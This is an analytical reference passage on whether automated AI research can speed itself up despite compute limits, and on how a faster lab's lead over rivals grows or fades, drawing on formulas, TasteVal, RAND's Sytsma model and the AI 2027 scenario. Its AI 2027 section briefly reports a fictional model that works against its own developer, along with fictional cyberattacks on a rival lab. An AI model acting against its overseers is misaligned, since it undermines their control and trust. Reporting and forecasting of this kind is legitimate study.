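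The timing may also have a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic got the gain from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Reasoning models were probably the cause at OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes to them the acceleration it found in three of four capability measures. METR accepts that causes other than AI help probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI help accounts for most of the speed-up since. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's doubling is a one-time gain and is weak evidence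 about whether AI research is speeding itself up.

OpenAI's own data show a more recent and much larger change. In November, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

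It is unclear how much of this drop came from software. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it came largely from old research and new chips. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, released a model in about March that combined two years of accumulated human research, and trained several larger models in quick succession on compute it had not been able to use before. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks that more efficient use of compute has been a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Both could be true, but only OpenAI knows how much compute went into each model.

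Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful for research. In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss does not capture anything a model learns later from reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on Epoch's index, the gap is worth roughly a thirtyfold increase in compute.

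Loss can also improve without a matching gain in measured capability, as in 2026, when capability indexes showed no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better ones. So a base model that predicts text much better may gain less than expected when it reasons at length, as automated researchers do.

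## Do automated researchers run out of compute for experiments?

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. How much this slows research depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which nobody has measured well. If AI research works like American manufacturing, it could never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many automated researchers a developer ran. Tom Davidson thinks the limit is probably 30 times or higher. But much of past software progress seems to come from a few designs that help only with large amounts of compute, which is some reason to expect a lower limit than Davidson does.

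### A formula for the limit

Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research, L is research labor, human or automated, and K is experiment compute. If both count equally and both are set to 1 today, the speed of software progress compared with today is:

speed = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma) = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula for output becomes the square root of K × L, so extra labor always helps. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarce input limits output.

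If a developer keeps compute, K, at 1 and adds researchers, L, without limit, then L^ρ shrinks toward zero when ρ is negative. Only the compute term remains, so the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
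| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses this formula to quantify Epoch AI's doubts about software-only acceleration. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a top speed of 5.7. Estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives top speeds between about 2 and 100.

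A maximum speed-up of 5.7 times would rule out some forecasts for the first year of full automation, because even three years of progress in that year would require a sixfold speed-up.

Research would not stay at its top speed either, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard. Research that starts at 5.7 times today's pace would then slow to today's pace once software is 5.7 times as efficient, which is about nine months of progress at the recent rate. That is less than the tenfold gain at which Erdil and Barnett expect the acceleration to end. Research that starts at 32 times today's pace would make about a year and a half of progress, measured at the recent rate, before slowing to today's pace.

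### Is AI research like a factory?

The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. Over that range, ρ makes little difference: doubling the labor multiplies speed by 1.41 if ρ is 0, 1.38 if it is −0.4 and 1.33 if it is −1. Automated researchers could raise the ratio a thousandfold, and the same three values of ρ would then multiply speed by 32, 4.9 and 2. A small measurement error in the manufacturing data can therefore lead to a very large error in a forecast of AI research speed.

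Factory data also show what happens when a company hires more workers, but automated researchers could be better and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. That gain would need no new chips, and it is slightly above the maximum speedup that the manufacturing figure allows from any improvement in labor.

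Companies adapt to a new mix of inputs over time. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to 0, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms invent ways of working that suit whatever has become plentiful. In most industries that takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks automated researchers might reorganize their own work in days or weeks.

The history of AI research is also hard to reconcile with a strongly negative ρ. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while research labor grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, adding more of one of them should by now be nearly worthless. Yet AI companies pay researchers very high salaries and buy all the chips they can get.

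Davidson finds that argument convincing against the simple formula but sees a way around it. The relevant input may be the number of experiments close in size to a developer's largest models, not the raw amount of compute. The largest models have grown at least as fast as the compute for testing them, so that number has probably not risen, and neither input has far outgrown the other.

Much of the dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they don't, a software improvement that lets the same chips do twice as much work allows a developer to run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This in effect doubles both K and L, so the speed of research doubles whatever the value of ρ. Progress then accelerates as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

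If experiments do have to grow with the models, better software lets a developer run more automated researchers but not more experiments. Developers usually use an efficiency gain to train a stronger model with the same compute, so an experiment at a tenth of that model's scale still takes a tenth of that compute.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so experiments near that size became rarer, but this did not slow algorithmic progress. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, suspects that Davidson overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is minor for a leading developer, but it uses far more compute than small tests did a few years ago. It may be just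 large enough to reveal which ideas will work at full size.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a value in this range would matter little until research labor had grown more than a thousandfold. But in the table, research with a thousand times the labor is already only a third as fast at a ρ of −0.2 as at 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. An essay for Epoch AI puts the chance of similar progress at about 15%.

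### Evidence from what developers bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for its research. When chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy many more chips per employee. A company that can't will buy only what its staff need. The strength of that response is the elasticity:

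ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute easy substitutes. When they counted experiments near the size of each company's largest model instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

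The two answers differ because calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, since models grew faster than chip prices fell. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on both. Buyers spend a growing share on something that gets cheaper when they can easily switch to it, and on something that gets more expensive when they have no alternative.

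In Whitfill and Wu's model, software-only acceleration requires r above 1 if σ is above 1, and r above 2 if σ is exactly 1 and compute and labor count equally. If σ is below 1, it requires software to become easier to improve as it gets better. Human researchers alone could then have set off runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had few direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the estimate of −0.10, which also uses training compute as an explanatory variable. With research compute fixed at a third of training compute, the two cancel out, and the result depends only on how the number of employees moved with wages and chip prices.

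Other estimates of how developers divide their compute are very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. The spending listed as training in OpenAI's accounts probably includes many experiments. Developers clearly value experiments highly, but the large share of compute that experiments take doesn't show how much researchers could achieve with fewer of them.

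### Improvements that work only at scale

Past improvements also give some idea of whether researchers can do without large experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

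Most of the missing gain may come from improvements that help more as compute grows. The largest was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard and a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. If the trend continues up to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the gains, measured in doublings, that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

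The extrapolation covers a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 calculations and the 2023 figure is for more than 10^22. The Epoch AI essay treats the evidence as suggestive but argues that better training data also explains much of the progress. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which fits an explanation based on data better than one based on scale. If data does explain much of the progress, automated researchers might advance a lot by building better training tasks, though those gains could also depend on scale.

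Josephson and his colleagues sorted past advances by whether they help small models. They tested several on a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, the advances that work at any size made training about 3.5 times as efficient, while the transformer made it 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory while a model runs, is an example of an advance that depends on scale. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious. Automated researchers limited to small tests could overlook similar ideas.

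Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer has to run a large experiment to rule out each one, and more automated researchers would produce more of them.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute could slow both the discovery and the use of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues write their extreme case as C = min(A, T) × T, where C is an AI system's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T later doubles to 200 while A stays at 1,000, C rises to 40,000.

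In this extreme case, a leader with a fixed stock would pile up algorithms it could not use, and a rival with twice as many chips could get four times as much out of the same algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim the real relationship is this severe, since researchers on a fixed stock would look for methods that suit it.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure AI progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. If algorithms improve only through experiments, these trends imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute takes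 twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. In both families, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly the same way, although it leveled off a little among the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

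The model assumes away software-only acceleration by leaving out research labor, so its forecast isn't evidence against such acceleration. That assumption would be most doubtful in the first year of automated research. Events in 2026 could in principle test it. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace doubled, the model implies that the company's research compute also began to double twice as often, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

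### Getting more out of each experiment

The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run its AI coding tools rose 100-fold. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't rise that much again. A company that believed it was short only of experiments would not have diverted chips to coding tools. However, much of the AI coding probably replaced work that people used to do, so the rise doesn't show that labor can replace experiments.

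A more direct test is how much AI systems can learn from a fixed amount of experimenting. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight research tasks, such as choosing the data to pretrain a small language model on. The AI system under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard.

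Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the formula, this has the same effect as multiplying K by 2.3, so the top speed would rise by the same factor, from 5.7 to about 13 if ρ is −0.4. The advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that continued for a year, the top speed would rise 16-fold.

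That is a strong conclusion to draw from eight tasks that need one chip each and that a program can score in minutes. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the two models they tried did about half as well, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The final quality of the models' results, ignoring how quickly they got there, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of a speed-up. None of the 540 AI submissions that they classified contained a truly new component. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the lack of novelty may reflect what 40 hours on one chip allows more than the limits of AI.

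Better experiments would also strengthen the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues found too weak to sustain itself. At the recent TasteVal pace, each point on Epoch's capability index makes experiments about 15% more productive, a gain that Cunningham and colleagues did not include in their estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, with this gain included, the loop in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself for most plausible values of the remaining inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under favorable assumptions, and not even then if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

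Spending more on reasoning has diminishing returns. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose about 1.4 times for 53% more money, and the gain was not statistically clear. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found improvements at low cost but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human effort kept producing gains for longer.

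### Training runs that take months

Some delays come from how long a step takes, not from the number of chips. Adding researchers can't shorten a training run that takes several months. If every advance had to wait for a new model, the feedback loop would complete only a few cycles a year.

Eth and Davidson argue in a report for Forethought that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so they could also make them shorter. If software became eight times as efficient, a model that took 90 days to train could be trained in about 11 days, but it would be no more capable. The developer could instead split the gain, using about 2.8 times as much effective compute in a run of about 32 days.

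Many improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. For example, developers can add reasoning to a model they have already pretrained. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though those models cost more to run.

Some experiments also can't start until others finish, because the result of one determines the design of the next. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but only faster experiments let it complete more successive rounds in the same time. TasteVal measures progress on a single chip that runs one experiment at a time, so the 2.3-fold gain is a saving in time. A leader with plenty of automated researchers would gain most from research whose steps take hours, and least from research whose steps take weeks on thousands of chips.

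### How a developer could find out

A leading developer could largely settle the question by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and suggest two cheaper versions. One uses automated researchers in place of people. In the other, managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

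Doubling the labor would reveal very little about ρ, because the formula predicts similar speeds for different values of ρ. With a hundred times the labor and the same compute, the formula predicts a speed of 10 if ρ is 0, 6 if it is −0.2, 3.9 if it is −0.4 and 2 if it is −1. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many copies of a model on one team's problem for a few weeks.

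OpenAI may already have rough evidence from August, when its restrictions on Astra research more than halved the chips for reinforcement learning on models of that class. It could compare the researchers' progress before and after to estimate how far they could make up for the lost chips, although many of them probably moved to other models.

The trial should also vary how large an experiment each team may run, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on that point. Some teams could use at most a thousandth of the largest training run's compute for any one test, and others up to a tenth. The developer would then try every team's best ideas at full size. If ideas from small tests worked as well as those from large tests, the developer could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips as its software improved. If they failed much more often, progress on a fixed stock of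 chips would depend on how many large tests the developer could run.

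## How does faster research turn into a lead over rivals?

The first developer to automate its research could be several years of progress ahead of its rivals within months. But if a rival has as many chips and automates half a year later, the lead will probably end within about two years, before anyone could build a fab in response. After that, the developer with more compute is ahead, regardless of which one automated first.

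### Two labs with equal compute

The model below is this reference's own illustration and uses round numbers. Lab A automates its research at month 0, and Lab B follows the same path h years later. Before a lab automates, it makes one year of progress per year. Afterward it makes m years of progress per year, until its software has advanced by S years' worth of progress and hits the compute ceiling.

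Suppose first that there is no ceiling. B takes h years to reach the point where A automated, and in that time A makes m × h years of progress at the pre-automation pace. Then B automates too and both move at the same speed, so the gap in progress stays at m × h years. If h = 0.5 and m = 10, B is always six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress grows from half a year to five years.

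With a ceiling, A stalls after S/m years. B reaches the same level h years later, so the gap closes after h + S/m years. At the moment B automates, the gap is m × h or S, whichever is smaller. For h = 0.5 and m = 10, the gap in years of progress at the old pace is:

| Month | No ceiling | S = 3 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
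| 12 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If S is 3, A stalls in the fourth month. The gap peaks at slightly over 3 years, because B has not yet reached the point where A automated its research. It closes after about 10 months. If S is 10, the gap stays at 5 years until A stalls at month 12, and it closes at month 18.

A fab that either lab ordered at month 0 would deliver large numbers of chips three to five years later, long after the gap had closed. A rival that instead joined the queue for chips would wait more than twelve months. Those chips would arrive too late to matter if S is 3, and in the last few months of the gap if S is 10. For a five-year gap to last the four years a fab might take, S would have to be 35, more than twice the top of Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16.

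A bigger speed-up makes the lead larger but also shorter:

| Pace after automation (m) | Peak gap, S = 3 | Closes after | Peak gap, S = 10 | Closes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 24 months | 1 year | 66 months |
| 4 | 2 years | 15 months | 2 years | 36 months |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 10 months | 5 years | 18 months |
| 30 | 3.4 years | 7 months | 10.2 years | 10 months |

A lead that lasts as long as it takes to build a fab is therefore small, at least between labs with equal compute. The longest entries are also the least reliable, because no lab's stock of chips stays fixed for three years or more.

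Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, with about four years of progress in the first year, is closest to the row for m = 4. Progress in the simulation slows gradually instead of stopping. A rival following the same path half a year later would be roughly two years of progress behind at month 6. By month 24, the gap would be back to about half a year.

### What happens if the labs differ

Compute matters less than software while software is improving quickly, and more once that improvement slows. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a lab with ten times as many chips as a rival has a capability ceiling one year of progress higher. Having twice as many chips raises the ceiling by about 0.3 years.

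Suppose B starts six months behind A but has twice as many chips, with S = 3 for A. B reaches A's limit after about 10 months and passes it, ending 0.3 years of progress ahead. Both labs can then advance only as fast as their hardware does. If their chip stocks double every ten months, A needs ten months to reach B's current level, so B's lead in calendar time is ten months.

B may also catch up sooner if it has more chips, because it can run more automated researchers and experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and tripling it about 1.9 times. If B had three times A's chips and S were 10, the gap would still reach five years at month 6, but B would overtake A at about month 12. Google could come close to B's position if it gave its researchers all its chips, which at the end of 2025 amounted to nearly three times what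 OpenAI used.

If A has the extra chips, slow hardware growth does protect its lead, and the gap never closes completely. With twice as many chips as B, A keeps a 0.3-year lead after both have stalled, and B's calendar lag grows from six months to ten.

Copying reduces h. If B could copy enough to automate after three months instead of six, the gap would peak at 2.5 years and close three months earlier. Copying can also speed up the whole field. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) simulated several labs whose discoveries feed into one another's research. In one scenario, no lab's own feedback was strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but the labs could sustain one together. They went from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it in 2.8 years, versus 6.1 years when labs shared little. Burtsev chose the simulation's inputs to illustrate mechanisms and did not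 estimate them from data.

The pace could also build up gradually. Suppose A moves at twice the old pace at month 0 and its pace doubles every six months. With h = 0.5 and S = 10, the gap is 1.4 years at month 6, 2.9 at month 12 and 5.7 at about month 18, when A stalls. Six months later the gap is gone. At month 17 the lead would be growing faster than ever, with no sign that it was about to end.

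Burtsev's model also limits how quickly an advantage can compound. Suppose each gain in research ability leads to a further gain 1.5 times as large, and each cycle takes half a year because the lab must train, test and deploy a new model. A small advantage then doubles about every ten months at best, however much compute the lab has. To go faster, the lab would have to shorten the cycle.

Both labs' compute also keeps growing as chips ordered earlier arrive. If their compute doubles every ten months, the ceiling rises by about four months' worth of progress a year. With m = 10, the gap then closes less than a month later than it otherwise would. This common growth therefore changes little. Which lab leads after software progress stalls depends on any lasting difference in their shares of compute.

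### RAND's model of lasting dominance

The two-lab model leaves out money. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, includes it, but for two economies instead of two companies. It examines when a temporary lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance.

Sytsma tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in technology (T), in how widely each economy uses AI (D, for deployment), in hardware (H) and in income (Y). The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

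change in T = a × T + b × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = c × T − d × D − e × (D − H, if D is larger)

change in H = f × Y − g × H

If a is negative, the technology gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself. The b term represents what an economy learns from using AI, and the f term represents the part of its extra income that it spends on hardware. The e term slows deployment once it exceeds what the hardware can support.

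Two conditions give four cases. Hardware either limits deployment or doesn't, and investment responds to higher productivity either quickly or slowly.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if technology and deployment strengthen each other faster than the follower catches up | The lead grows if extra income buys hardware fast enough |
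| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays |

A hardware shortage first slows the leader by keeping it from deploying its better AI widely. But the shortage can also protect the leader, because its higher income lets it buy more of the scarce hardware. When investment is fast and hardware is scarce, the lead grows if b × f is larger than a × (f − g).

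For example, suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by about 20% a year without feedback (a = −0.2, g = 0.2) and learning from deployment is strong (b = 0.9). At f = 0.01, the left side is 0.009 and the right side is 0.038, so the lead fades. At f = 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. The lead starts to grow once f passes about 0.036, which in Sytsma's calibration means spending 3.6% of national output on AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, or about 3% of American output. An American lead could therefore be near the point where it sustains itself through hardware, but only if learning from deployment is as strong as in this example, which nobody has measured.

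Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges: a from −0.30 to 0.50, b and c from 0 to 1, and f from 0.003 to 0.1. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap eventually closed in only about a fifth of the runs, whatever the length of the head start. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead kept growing slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

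| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

An eightfold longer head start raised the share by less than 20 percentage points. Whether the technology gap fed its own growth mattered most. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive a, meaning the gap did feed its own growth. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in another 80. In only two runs was the main cause technology and deployment strengthening each other without a hardware shortage, because runs that began that way usually hit a hardware limit as deployment grew.

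These shares reflect the chosen ranges more than real conditions. Because a was equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50, about five-eighths of the runs started with a positive a. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Sytsma derived the upper value from estimates of software-only acceleration, assuming that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after rivals had copied the rest. If rivals copied more, a would be lower.

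Sytsma's model also has no compute ceiling. When a is positive, the technology gap drives its own growth for all 20 years, whereas in the two-lab model the gap stops growing when software can't improve further. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a runaway lead would level off at a large but finite size. Sytsma's article of the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap when the technology gap drives its own growth, and 14.5 years when the lead grows through deployment and hardware. With a fixed stock of compute, software progress would probably stall long before either date, so the slower route through hardware may be more relevant.

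That route is also easier for the follower to block. Sytsma simulated a follower that responded once the leader was five times as rich, using measures such as controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chain. Medium-strength measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs in which technological advances did not speed up further advances, but in only 6% of the runs in which they did.

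### Leads and compute in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of automated AI research, makes specific assumptions about compute. In it, the competitors of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, start out 3 to 9 months behind. An h of half a year is in the middle of that range.

In August 2027 of the scenario, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. The Chinese developer DeepCent uses nearly all of China's share. It is two months behind OpenBrain, after stealing an earlier OpenBrain model. AI makes research 10 times as fast at DeepCent as it would be with people alone, and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain. DeepCent progresses more slowly mainly because it is short of compute.

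Kokotajlo and colleagues also allow for a ceiling. They note that if human researchers would have run into limits after 5 to 10 years, AI that worked 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days (S/m, with S between 5 and 10 years and m = 100). A rival two months behind would catch up within about 100 days if it had equal compute and no new approach raised the ceiling. In the story, however, OpenBrain's AI systems keep finding new approaches, and DeepCent has half the compute.

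The company in the scenario has more compute than any real developer had at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected the two or three largest users to have 15–20% each by the end of 2027, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year and the leader's 3.4-fold. Both grew faster in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled and OpenAI's roughly quadrupled, so a 20% share by late 2027 is plausible.

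The gap between OpenBrain and its American competitors is harder to match to real companies. In the scenario, the government can raise OpenBrain's share of compute from 20% to 50% by taking compute from the companies behind it, so those companies must hold at least 30%. The scenario's other ending puts their number at five, so they hold at least 6% each on average, and OpenBrain has up to about three times as much as a typical competitor. In reality, OpenAI had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind may have had as much as OpenAI. At the old pace, three times the compute would be worth a lasting lead of about half a year, and one and a half times would be worth about two months.

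Critics objected that the forecast gave too little weight to Chinese chips, pointing to a large Huawei system announced around the same time. One reply was that the system was only about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that American companies were investing four to five times as much. Epoch AI's later comparison of Huawei's Horinger site with Colossus 2 supports this reply, at least for the largest sites.

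In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows down because its best model appears to be working against it. This narrows its lead over DeepCent, and in November 2027 the government merges the American projects to protect that lead, which gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute. DeepCent still draws level by December, but by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with research running at 200 times the human pace against DeepCent's 150. These numbers were chosen for the scenario, so they are not evidence. The order of events does match the two-lab model, since OpenBrain loses its software lead in weeks and then regains the lead because it has more compute.

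### Turning a short lead into a lasting one

The most direct way is to use the temporary lead to secure a larger share of future chips. Once software progress stalls, a developer needs about three times its rival's compute to keep a lead equal to half a year of progress at the old pace. It has to sign contracts for the chips while it is ahead, but they can arrive later, as long as suppliers deliver them.

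Anthropic's growth in 2026 is the best evidence that a company with a popular product can quickly increase its compute relative to a strong rival. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, driven largely by demand for coding and AI agents. Its bill for rented compute was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 its compute spending was about four-fifths of OpenAI's planned quarterly average. Anthropic's spending therefore roughly doubled relative to OpenAI's in about a year. If the two companies had started level, the same change would have given Anthropic twice the compute, and OpenAI would have been about ten months behind once software progress stalled.

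But Anthropic was catching up, and a leader would find it harder to pull away from rivals that hold long contracts or own their chips. A developer's share of the world's compute also grows slowly. In an Epoch AI example, developers quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. At that rate, a leader that started with the same compute as a rival would need about four years to have three times as much, if the rival's compute grew as fast as the world's. The software lead in the main example would have closed after 10 to 18 months, so the leader would have to keep its customers and investors for years after its models had stopped being clearly better.

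A government could transfer compute much faster. In the story AI 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private production, to move most of the trailing companies' compute to OpenBrain in about a month. The companies agree not to resist in return for a place in the project. Real companies might fight such an order in court.

A leader could also slow its rivals. In the same scenario, American cyberattacks eventually slow DeepCent's research by 40%. If A did this to B in the two-lab model, with S = 10, the gap would peak at 7 years instead of 5 and close after 26 months instead of 18. But B would still catch up unless the attacks continued or destroyed hardware. An earlier round of attacks in the scenario fails because China has already disconnected its main data center from outside networks. In reality, no developer's AI has slowed another's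 research by anything close to 40%.

Governments can protect an existing compute advantage by restricting chip sales. Anthropic, which has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage by making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such a policy. Still, the argument fits the two-lab model, in which a rival with much less compute has a lower ceiling and can't catch up completely by copying software.

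Burtsev's simulations compare a lab that uses AI in its research with the same lab without any help from AI, so the lead they imply applies to a rival that never automates its research. In one simulation, AI progress speeds itself up only briefly, and the effect fades well before AI reaches human level, but the lab still gets there in about 13 years instead of 24. A rival that automated six months later would get most of the same benefit.

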